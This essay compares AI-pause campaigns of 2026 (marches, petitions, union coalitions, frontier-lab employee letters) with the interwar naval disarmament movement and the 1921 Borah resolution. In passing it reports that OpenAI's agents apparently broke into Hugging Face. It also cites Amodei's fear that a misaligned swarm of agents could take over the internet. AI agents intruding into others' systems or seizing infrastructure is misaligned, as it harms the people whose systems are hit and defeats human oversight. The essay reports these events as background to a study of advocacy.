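According to the essay, PauseAI starts local groups in Germany without chapels or clubs to build on. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups finds a possible leader, travels to the city, helps with leaflets and runs a first event. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader moves away. In the early years, groups sometimes ended because one or two volunteers got busy. A League of Nations Union branch in a chapel, by contrast, would still have a building and a congregation after its secretary left.

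PauseAI can grow quickly when the news is bad. A Guardian report, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Pull the plug*, says that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. They reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The summer's events barely showed up in responses to Gallup's monthly question, so the incidents seem to have strongly affected a small number of people rather than the public as a whole. Even if 681 people signed up every week for a year, PauseAI would gain about 35,000 volunteers, less than a tenth of the Union's peak membership. But a volunteer does more than someone who pays a subscription and receives a journal, so the gap in useful work would be smaller.

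Pull the Plug, a British group, is smaller still, with about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group says in its *About Us* that it is not against AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about the technology. Formosa Deportiva adds that an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry backs the group, and that technology insiders also fund several other campaigns. It is odd for a movement against the industry to depend on the industry's money, though the League of Nations Union also had rich patrons.

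Stop the AI Race, whose rally outside OpenAI drew around 150 people, works on a similar scale. Other organisations do little to recruit members. ControlAI briefs politicians and drafts policy. The Future of Life Institute collects signatures, and its statement against superintelligence had more than 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety. That is a lot for this field, but people who sign a statement online may never hear of one another, and nobody can call them to a meeting in a congressman's district.

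Da Rui and Fournes think these organisations need one another. They imagine a ControlAI expert giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. The member believes it but does nothing, because her constituents write to her about other things. In their account, PauseAI is supposed to supply the letters about AI. The argument is sensible, but it means the briefings will have limited effect until PauseAI or another group has far more people.

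### Unions, churches and parents

The quickest way for AI campaigners to gain more people is to enlist existing organizations, as the interwar movements did, and they have started to do so. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the successor to Gompers's federation. The endorsers cross party lines and include both the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

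A second coalition leans further left. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October 2026. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports that the protest took place in more than 50 American cities. Stop the AI Race is one of the few partners founded to deal with AI. Most of the others, including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United, existed for other purposes and lent their names, as the women's clubs did in 1921.

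Signing a declaration commits an organisation to very little. Its leaders can sign quickly without asking the members, who may never find out. A better test of an organisation's commitment is whether it gives the cause staff time, money or a place in its negotiations with employers.

When unions use their bargaining power on AI, they focus on its use at work. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that clerical and technical workers at Yale University had been negotiating a contract for 14 months when they held their largest rally since 1983. They wanted better benefits and limits on the university's use of AI tools. They accused Yale of introducing one tool without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires, and their bargaining officer told the university to prepare for a strike, a threat for which PauseAI has no equivalent.

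Even this power has limits. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) describes how nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in New York went on strike and won a contract with protections against automation. A few months later the hospital laid off 12 experienced nurses and, according to their union, replaced them with AI software. The nurses have a strong grievance and union, but none of the AI restraint campaign's four demands quite fits their case. A pause on training frontier models would not have saved their jobs, because the software already existed. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association also spoke about the workplace when he joined the October protest, demanding "Schools, not screens," according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

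The churches may have the most room to grow. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI and human dignity, as da Rui and Fournes mention. An encyclical is a teaching letter for the whole Church, so it could reach the Catholics whom the League of Nations Union failed to recruit. But it only reaches a parish if a priest takes it up, and he might preach on work or the dignity of the person without mentioning frontier models. The Federal Council's ministers had an easier subject, since anyone could understand a request to build fewer battleships.

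Local opposition to data centres can quickly bring new supporters to an old organisation. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a century old and better known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000.

### The people who build it

Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

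The naval campaign had no close parallel to this. In 1921 the American navy's own experts wanted to finish the ships, and Hughes overruled them. The League of Nations Union had a surprising number of military men among its leaders, but they were not in charge of building the fleet, and a critic in 1929 dismissed them as "disgruntled generals, and disappointed admirals".

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that development could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case the world needs one, but did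 not ask for the slowdown itself.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

*A count by Andrew Trask on the day of publication, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, as relayed by Mowshowitz.*

About 4 per cent of staff at these three companies had signed, though the share was much higher among their best-known people. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it was not a revolt against management. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

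Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. "Pacing does not mean halting", he added, so his plan is closer to safety rules than to a pause.

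All this can be read as a warning from people who see models months before the public does. Some of what they wrote is too particular to sound like public relations. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed as Xerxes explained that his field can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Amodei's change of mind also gives this reading some support. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months.

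The other reading is that slowing down benefits the leading companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf, who often criticizes technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, that all the proposals would benefit it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He adds that the banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are in the banks only because the law puts them there.

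The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects harsher criticism. The investor David Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the proposal a cartel. A few days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had suggested that AI companies talk up security dangers because they plan to sell security products. Gomez and Huang have interests of their own, since Cohere would have to follow rules that its larger competitors helped to write and a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

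Sacks's point is the weakest of these, because a company that stops alone falls behind while the others continue. He suggests an agreement among the companies, which is more or less what Amodei asked for, and Amodei thinks parts of it would need government help because of competition law. Karpf's case is better because it doesn't require anyone to be lying, and it explains why the proposals go as far as they do and no further. What a company gives up with each step is probably a better guide than anyone's sincerity. Companies gave up nothing by signing the letter. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw the offer. OpenAI gave up more when it paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks, though it then released the model.

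The builders are valuable to the wider campaign as witnesses. They have few votes, but a politician who would ignore a protester may listen to a chief scientist. If a few hundred senior researchers stopped work, they could also slow a laboratory sooner than any march could, but they have not used this power. Unlike clerical workers at Yale, the signatories did not threaten to stop work.

The risk is that the companies building AI will set the terms. Once Altman and Amodei are calling for pacing, a politician can support them, feel that he has answered the alarm, and do nothing about the pause or the treaty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He argued that nobody would keep a bridge open while experts debated whether its chance of collapse was 2 per cent or 90. Mowshowitz replied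 that stronger wording would have lost signatures. That is probably true, and having the companies on board meant accepting softer wording.

### Where the coalitions divide

The interwar movement included strict pacifists, who rejected all war, and supporters of the League of Nations, who wanted collective security, under which League members would act together against an aggressor, by arms if necessary. Strict pacifists considered that war too, but both groups could support naval limitation without settling this disagreement. Pacifists could welcome every ship scrapped, and League supporters could expect smaller national fleets to make joint action easier.

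The question became hard to avoid in 1935, when Italy invaded Abyssinia, a fellow member of the League. Lord Robert Cecil, who led the League of Nations Union, allied it with the International Peace Campaign, a movement further to the left. One of the Campaign's four points called for collective security, and Yearwood says it mattered considerably within the Union whether groups could join without accepting that point. The Union's secretary had reservations about the alliance, and people began to see the Union as a source of propaganda rather than education. By 1939 its membership had halved, and only 9,000 people still took *Headway*. Cecil's turn to the left was one cause, and another was a Franco-British plan to appease Italy, which had already destroyed much of the League's credibility.

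Some AI campaigners want to prevent human extinction, while others are fighting what AI is doing now to jobs, art, children and the environment. The two camps marched together in London early in 2026. PauseAI described its British branch as seeking a global pause on frontier research, and its partner, Pull the Plug, as concerned with the harms of current products. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that nobody had to choose. By the end of the year each group was holding its own march. The people Yeni Şafak interviewed at PauseAI UK's march spoke mostly about extinction. Pull the Plug's invitation to its march, in *Let People Control AI*, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction.

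They also disagree about tactics. Pull the Plug's members disrupt industry events, which Fournes calls "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the companies present the whole movement as criminal. PauseAI's leaders refuse to associate with general hostility to AI, and their federation can withdraw the name from a chapter that drifts from that position. Some people in AI safety would rather not have a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects such a movement to fall for misguided proposals, and a former climate activist who fears that allies who poorly understand the problem would overwhelm the safety campaigners. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, answered that experts underestimate what the public can understand.

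Leicht's worry is reasonable, but the people who care about extinction need allies because there are too few of them. When PauseAI UK's director handed out leaflets at a London tube station, passers-by talked to him about declining minds in schools and sloppy work in offices, and mainly young people brought up everyone dying. The teachers, nurses and actors whose unions could supply members are also worried about the present.

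This division may be harder to manage than the interwar one. The same naval treaty could satisfy both pacifists and supporters of the League, at least for a while. Both AI camps say "slow down", but a measure that satisfies one can give the other nothing. A government could satisfy unions with a say over software at work, and parents with strict rules on chatbots for children, while companies went on training larger models as before.

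## How they campaigned: petitions, mass meetings, marches and open letters

AI campaigners use many of the peace movement's tactics but aim them at different audiences. Between the wars, campaigners mostly addressed governments and timed their biggest efforts for when those governments met to negotiate. AI campaigners have addressed chief executives, company staff, Congress, a mayor, investors and two presidents, sometimes several of them in one afternoon.

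### Mass meetings in 1921

Senator Borah's resolution proposed an agreement with Britain and Japan to cut naval building over five years. In January 1921 the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee changed this to a formal treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve. The Washington correspondent of the London *Morning Post*, whose dispatch is now in Papers Past, thought the change had killed the resolution. He had never seen the Senate ratify a treaty that a respectable minority opposed, and a strong minority wanted to leave the building programme alone until the American navy at least equalled the British.

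In late March the Women's Committee for World Disarmament held mass meetings in fifteen states. Borah told the Washington meeting that five powers had spent more on their armies and navies in 1920 than in the fourteen years before the war. The meeting adopted a resolution asking the new president, Harding, to summon an international disarmament conference. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, sent a telegram supporting disarmament by agreement with other nations if possible, and by example if necessary.

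The demand suited Harding because he could invite other governments to a conference without asking the Senate first. He would need the Senate later to approve any treaty, and the fifteen states where meetings were held elected 30 of its 96 members. But the press cable included the number of states and not the attendance, so newspaper readers could not have known whether the halls were full.

Once the conference was under way, campaigners could appeal directly to the delegates. The United States, Britain, France and Japan were negotiating a pact on their Pacific possessions, to replace Britain's alliance with Japan. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom held a disarmament meeting in a Washington auditorium, with Jane Addams presiding. The meeting condemned the pact and demanded that the United States join no alliance that left out any nation. *Mass Meeting Demands All Nations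 in Alliance* (1921), a press report, describes the march that followed. After an appeal from the platform by Margaret Crook, a minister who taught at Wellesley College, several hundred men and women took down the hall's banners, carried them to the Pan American building and planted them there in protest. Girls from a local high school led the way with banners and torches.

This march was about the size of the AI marches of 2026, and it did not stop the pact, which the four powers signed that December. The march also shows that the peace movement's support for the conference was conditional, since people who cheered Hughes's list of ships could still march against what his delegation negotiated next.

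### The deputation of 1930

On 6 February 1930, women from four of the five naval powers came to St James's Palace in London to address the naval conference. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister and conference chairman, received them with the chief American and Japanese delegates, Henry Stimson and Wakatsuki Reijiro. *Women and Disarmament*, a twopenny pamphlet from the Women's Peace Crusade, prints the speeches and the replies.

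The Americans represented eleven organisations with six million dues-paying members, who they said made up a quarter of the women's vote in the United States. The British represented more than two million women. In both cases only the societies' officers had signed, and a woman who belonged to two clubs was presumably counted twice. The Japanese delegates, Tsune Gauntlett and a Miss Hayashi, brought the actual signatures of 180,000 women, collected through 104 organisations, in a basket too heavy for the two women to lift onto the table. Gauntlett recalled that one of their earlier leaders had carried a similar petition to the Washington conference when she was nearly 90.

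Margery Corbett Ashby, who led the deputation, told the delegates that failure would cause great disappointment and that women would choose governments able to reduce armaments. MacDonald had reason to listen, because he had taken office after the 1929 election, the first in which British women voted on the same terms as men, and the Crusade had campaigned on disarmament during it. French and Japanese women could not vote, so their representatives could not give the same warning. Madame Rudler, for France, instead offered the blessings of millions of mothers and wives if the conference succeeded.

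Most of the speakers promised support and hardly mentioned what would happen if they were let down. Lady Horsley, speaking for Britain, was the firmest, urging the delegates to achieve a real reduction and not just limitation. MacDonald thanked the women warmly and asked them to imagine his difficulties. He warned that the agreement might fall short of what everyone wanted, and said they should remember that cancelling a planned ship was as good as scrapping one already afloat. Stimson praised their restraint and observed that trial by battle had taken at least a hundred years to abolish. Corbett Ashby replied that they were living in the age of the aeroplane, not the bullock cart.

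It is hard to say who was pressuring whom. The women wanted to stiffen the delegates' resolve, and MacDonald used the same meeting to prepare them for a modest treaty. A deputation suits a politician who already agrees with it, since it takes an hour and lets him tell his opponents that the public is behind him. Still, the French premier, André Tardieu, thought it worth explaining his absence to the press. He said he would have come if he had known that French women were taking part.

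### What a conference gave the campaigners

The eleven American organisations had run study groups on the causes of war for five years before they sent a delegation to London. Their 1930 annual meeting happened to fall on the eve of the naval conference, and Mrs Edgerton Parsons told MacDonald that this had moved them to act. A conference date gives the secretary of a small branch a deadline to plan around, and volunteers will work harder for three months than indefinitely. Newspapers also already have correspondents in the city, who need something to write about on days when the delegates meet in private.

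The conference also brought together the people who could agree to the campaigners' demand. In March 1921 campaigners could only ask Harding to start talks. By December representatives of every large navy were working in a few buildings in Washington, within walking distance of a public hall.

Finally, the agenda settled what to ask for, so pacifists and League supporters could make the same request. They sometimes had to keep it vague to agree on it. The American memorial asked for an end to competitive building and for lower costs, while the Japanese petition asked only that the conference lay a foundation for permanent peace. A woman could sign the Japanese petition even if she believed that Japan needed a larger share of the world's cruisers.

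Campaigners worked on a far larger scale in the 1930s. When the World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, women's organisations and others presented petitions with several million signatures. As that conference failed, Lord Robert Cecil and the League of Nations Union organised their own vote, the Peace Ballot of 1934–35. Volunteers took a paper with five questions to homes across Britain, and more than 11 million adults filled it in. Large majorities wanted Britain to stay in the League and wanted all nations to reduce their arms by agreement. A smaller majority supported using military force against an aggressor. The organisers aimed the ballot at British ministers, who faced an election in 1935. But the final result came in June of that year, six months after Japan had given notice to end the Washington treaty, so it was too late to save the limits on battleships.

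Nobody has called a conference to negotiate what AI campaigners want, so they have had to react to incidents, resignations and product launches, which they cannot schedule. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must build its capacity before such an opportunity arises, because it won't have time afterwards. That is sound advice, though it is harder to recruit people when the date is unknown.

### Marches against the AI race

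The London march of 28 February 2026 went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and briefly stopped traffic on a main road. It ended with an assembly where small groups discussed their fears about AI. Transformer reports an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak, and Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

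On 11 July the group Stop the AI Race led a march in San Francisco. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reports that "hundreds" of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives the lowest figure, just over 200. rf-news' *San Francisco* reports about 350 and calls the march the largest demonstration against AI development in American history, while Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400. Counts of these marches may therefore be wrong by a factor of two, but this matters little when comparing them with movements that had millions of members.

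The organisers' single demand was that the chief executive of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This is easy to accept, because the promise requires nothing of an executive until all the competitors have made it too. Financial Express reports that in January a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Making the commitments credible is harder, because the laboratories would need some way to check on one another.

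Marchers also hoped to reach the people watching from pavements and balconies. In an interview cited by Hindustan Times, Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher, admitted that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves, but she thought they could prompt others to contact their representatives.

In the autumn the demonstrators addressed more audiences. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”* describes a September march of a few dozen people in San Francisco, from OpenAI to City Hall. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic staff to quit, asked the mayor and supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI, and called for a global treaty. A mayor can declare an emergency but has no obvious power to stop a company from training a model. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on the last day of the technology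 conference that same month.

The walkout of 20 October, held in about 50 cities, was aimed at Congress. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised it, had launched only in August. In Boston, the organiser David Green told Boston 25 News that politicians needed to listen to the polls and that a grassroots effort had to engage them directly. Reaching that many cities is impressive for a two-month-old group, but only about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI, in the city where the movement has the most experience. Congress was also in recess, which made it a poor time to get a bill passed, though it may have been a good time to approach candidates.

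The demonstrations of 14 November came closest to the interwar method. Presidents Trump and Xi were to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following week, and the campaigners asked them only for a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to zougla.gr (2026). The same group had addressed chief executives in July, and it changed its demand to suit the two presidents.

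The campaigners had a date and a single demand, but little access to the two presidents, who were meeting on another continent, had many other things to discuss and had received no deputation. By contrast, the women in 1930 had an hour with the chairman, and the marchers in 1921 could leave their banners outside the delegates' building. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the San Francisco rally, conceded that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but argued that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

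Five days later, on 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) describes small protests on both coasts to coincide with the listing. The protesters had no agreed demand. Some people in New York wanted to freeze AI, and they also carried flags calling for an end to wars and to the federal immigration enforcement agency. Police made several arrests. In San Francisco, a group called Ban RSI wanted a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own abilities, while one protester asked colleagues not to buy the shares.

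| Date in 2026 | Place | People | Main audience | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | about 300 at peak | chief executives | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco | nearly 200 (organiser's count) | chief executives | Financial Express |
| 11 July | San Francisco | about 350 | chief executives | rf-news |
| 20 October | San Francisco, one of some 50 cities | about two dozen | Congress | KQED |
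| 14 November | San Francisco, with rallies planned in about 20 cities | about 150 | Trump and Xi | La Nación |
| 19 November | New York | about 30 | Anthropic and its investors | Elbadil |
| Late November | London | hundreds | governments | Yeni Şafak |

Attendance did not grow steadily. It held up in London, even though PauseAI UK marched without Pull the Plug in November. San Francisco's largest march took place before the Hugging Face break-in became public. After that, and after a run of alarming news in September, fewer people came to march there.

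### The superintelligence statement and messages to Congress

Between the wars, petitioners handed their signatures to particular officials. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has no addressee. Its stated purpose is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It was meant to show people who privately held this view how many others shared it, so that they could express it without looking like cranks. That explains the emphasis on famous names. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) mentions Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump. It adds that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's March 2023 letter, which did have an addressee.

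The statement gathered over 15,000 signatures on its first day, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Its current total is less certain. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The larger number is probably the more recent one, since signatures accumulate.

The Japanese petition of 1930 is a fair comparison for the superintelligence statement, because both consist of individual signatures. Only women signed the petition, and they could not vote, but it gathered 180,000 signatures in a country of about 64 million people. That was 0.28 per cent of the population, or one person in about 360. The superintelligence statement is open to the whole world and has 134,015 signatories. Even if all of them lived in the United States, which has about 340 million people,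 they would make up 0.04 per cent of the population, or one person in about 2,500. The Japanese share was about seven times higher. To match it, American campaigners would need roughly 960,000 signatures from Americans alone.

Signing at the front door also takes more effort than signing the statement. A person at the door has to stop what they are doing and talk to a canvasser, who may be a neighbour and may come back. Someone signing the statement only types a name and an email address, alone, and can forget about it a minute later. The institute confirms the email address, filters out duplicates and has a member of staff review the names, so the signatories are probably real people, but these checks don't make signing any harder.

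Some people sign on the doorstep because refusing a neighbour face to face is embarrassing, so a doorstep signature is not always more sincere than an online one. Doorstep canvassing takes more effort from the campaign than from the signer. The Peace Ballot needed people willing to go door to door for months, and a politician who saw its results could infer that his constituency had such people and that they might canvass against him. A large online total might come from many volunteers or from one celebrity's post. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) still treated online signatures as worth measuring separately from opinion. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, they recorded both real signatures on the petition site Change.org and people's views on what the government should do about AI.

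A message to a legislator has a clearer audience than a public statement. Resistbot, an American service, lets people sign a letter to Congress by sending a text message. Its letter *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 1,893 signers, 881 of them from the previous week. *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, a request for binding rules that include a ban on unapproved recursive self-improvement, had 1,394. If nobody signed both and the signers were spread evenly, the average member of the House would have heard from seven or eight constituents. A congressional office would hardly notice that many, though this is a minimum because people also write to Congress in other ways.

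The Future of Life Institute has also organised an event closer to the meetings of 1921, a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, which Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) describes. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers. Sanders used his speech to press for an AI treaty at the Trump–Xi meeting two months later, and cited Reagan's agreement with Gorbachev as proof that rivals could reach one. The campaign therefore had a senator making its demand, as Borah had done in March 1921, but it lacked the other fourteen states.

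### Hunger strikes, blockades and interruptions

A small movement can use tactics that need few people but ask a lot of each one. Michael Trazzi, who founded Stop the AI Race, first attracted attention in 2025 with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, where he demanded a freeze on AI development. The company's staff were the most exposed to the strike because they had to walk past him. Hassabis made his remark about a collective pause some months later, but he was answering a journalist, and Financial Express' account does not connect the remark to the strike.

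In February 2025 the group Stop AI gave notice of a sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's offices, with six or more protesters prepared to be arrested. Its aims were to close the company and to ban artificial general intelligence for good. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three protesters for trespassing. Six people can't keep a large company closed, so a blockade of this size mostly serves to attract news coverage. At the much larger march in July 2026, police closed streets for the demonstrators, and rf-news reports no confrontations.

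Pull the Plug, a group of about 300 people, interrupts events. Formosa Deportiva describes how three of its members entered a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was addressing a dinner. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted, and the third, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it, filmed them as they were thrown out. She said she wanted to show other people that they were not powerless. A month earlier, another member had climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and given a speech. The video received 153,000 likes on Instagram, which is more than the number of signatures on the superintelligence statement, although liking a video takes even less effort than signing a statement.

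### Whether protest changes minds about AI

Fournes thinks disruption damages the cause, and Pull the Plug disagrees. There appears to be no published experiment on how AI protests affect opinion. The nearest evidence concerns the climate movement in Britain.

Social Change Lab, which researches protest, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the radical climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. The researchers were looking for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes people warmer towards a moderate one, in this case Friends of the Earth. They found signs of it, along with some trends towards polarisation. Other events between the two surveys might account for part of the change.

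Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a later project that tested news coverage of protests. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article they could find on disruptive environmental protests over two years, picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed them to a sample of adults. The effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mainly positive. Using real articles strengthens the design because most people encounter blockades only through the news. In experiments on other causes, however, people identified less with a movement as its tactics became more extreme.

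These results apply poorly to AI campaigns. The Social Change Lab researchers suspect that the radical flank effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Most British people had heard of both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Few could say how PauseAI differs from Pull the Plug, so a disrupted dinner might affect how people see both groups or go unnoticed.

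Researchers have tested campaigners' messages about AI more directly than their methods of protest. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues from this that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to make AI matter more to the public, and that demand for rules on the graver dangers would follow. It is doubtful that this demand would follow, because rules on everyday harms need not limit frontier AI. The advice is also awkward for the people who organise most of the marches, since they are marching about the risk of extinction.

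## Who pays and who owns: warships on public budgets, AI on private capital

In 1921 Congress could halt American warship construction simply by not approving more money, because the navy depended on yearly appropriations. The government also owned the ships, so once it had agreed to scrap them, no private owner could object. Frontier AI, by contrast, is funded and owned by private companies. Campaigners who want to slow it therefore need governments to take new action, which is usually harder than getting them to withhold funding.

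### The Borah resolution, December 1920 to July 1921

Senator Borah's first proposal, in December 1920, was that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to halve naval construction for five years. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, considered this well timed in its editorial *Practical Disarmament* (1920). The League of Nations had already discussed disarmament, but Japan had refused to be bound while the United States was proposing to double its naval appropriations, an objection that Borah's proposal answered.

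The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution on 20 January 1921, after rewriting it to require a formal treaty and leave the size of the cut to the negotiators. According to the *Morning Post* correspondent's report, available on Papers Past, Senator Philander Knox moved the treaty requirement, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge wanted no action until Harding took office in March. Harding had consulted both men on foreign policy, so people assumed they spoke for him, although they denied it.

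In February an Illinois congressman named Brooks moved to withhold funds from the 1916 building programme until Harding called a disarmament conference. The House defeated the motion and voted the money, according to *Naval Armaments*, a press cable of the time. The funding bill did not become law before the Congress ended in March, so the House took up a new one in April. The Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921) reported that the House defeated every disarmament proposal and passed the $396 million bill by 217 votes to 15. Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House, warned that disarmament might fail unless the government handled it with extreme care, and indicated that this was Harding's view.

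Borah now tried to attach his proposal to the naval bill in the Senate. A committee could ignore a separate resolution, but Congress had to pass a naval bill because the navy's money for the year ran out on 30 June. The Senate's naval committee followed Harding's wishes and rejected the amendment on 4 May, according to *Senate Committee Supports Harding's Wishes on Disarmament Issue* (2021), a post on the history blog JFK+50 that summarises the *New York Tribune*. Borah and a Democratic senator, William King, then held up the whole bill. By 16 May the Senate had not voted on any of its provisions, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921).

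Supporters of a big navy still had a majority in the Senate. On 24 May they won a test vote, 45 to 23, to keep 120,000 men in the service, and the bill grew to nearly $500 million, according to JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021). The next day the Senate voted 74 to 0 for Borah's amendment, which authorised and requested the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing their naval programmes.

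The Senate had a two-to-one majority for a large navy, yet it voted unanimously for a conference on shrinking it. Borah's amendment, unlike Brooks's, withheld no money, so a senator could vote for both the ships and the conference in the same bill and appeal to supporters of each.

Mondell conferred with Harding and confirmed that the president still opposed the amendment, according to JFK+50 (2021). In early June, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee proposed a substitute that merely agreed with Harding's stated aim of calling a conference. Harding then gave way on the wording, writing to Mondell that he was "vastly more concerned" about a favourable attitude in Congress than about the form it took. The House adopted Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4, as the Auckland Star's *Armaments Limitation* (1921) reported. Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* records the Senate's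 agreement to the final bill on 6 July.

| Date in 1921 | Chamber | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | House | Passes the naval bill with no disarmament clause | 217 to 15 |
| 25 May | Senate | Adds Borah's amendment | 74 to 0 |
| 1 June | Senate | Passes the whole bill | 54 to 17 |
| 28 June | House | Accepts the two chambers' compromise on the bill | 221 to 95 |
| By 3 July | House | Accepts Borah's amendment | 330 to 4 |
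| 6 July | Senate | Agrees to the final bill | 43 to 7 |

On 8 July the State Department asked the British, Japanese, French and Italian governments whether they would attend a conference. Harding signed the naval act on 12 July, so he began to carry out Congress's request four days before it became law.

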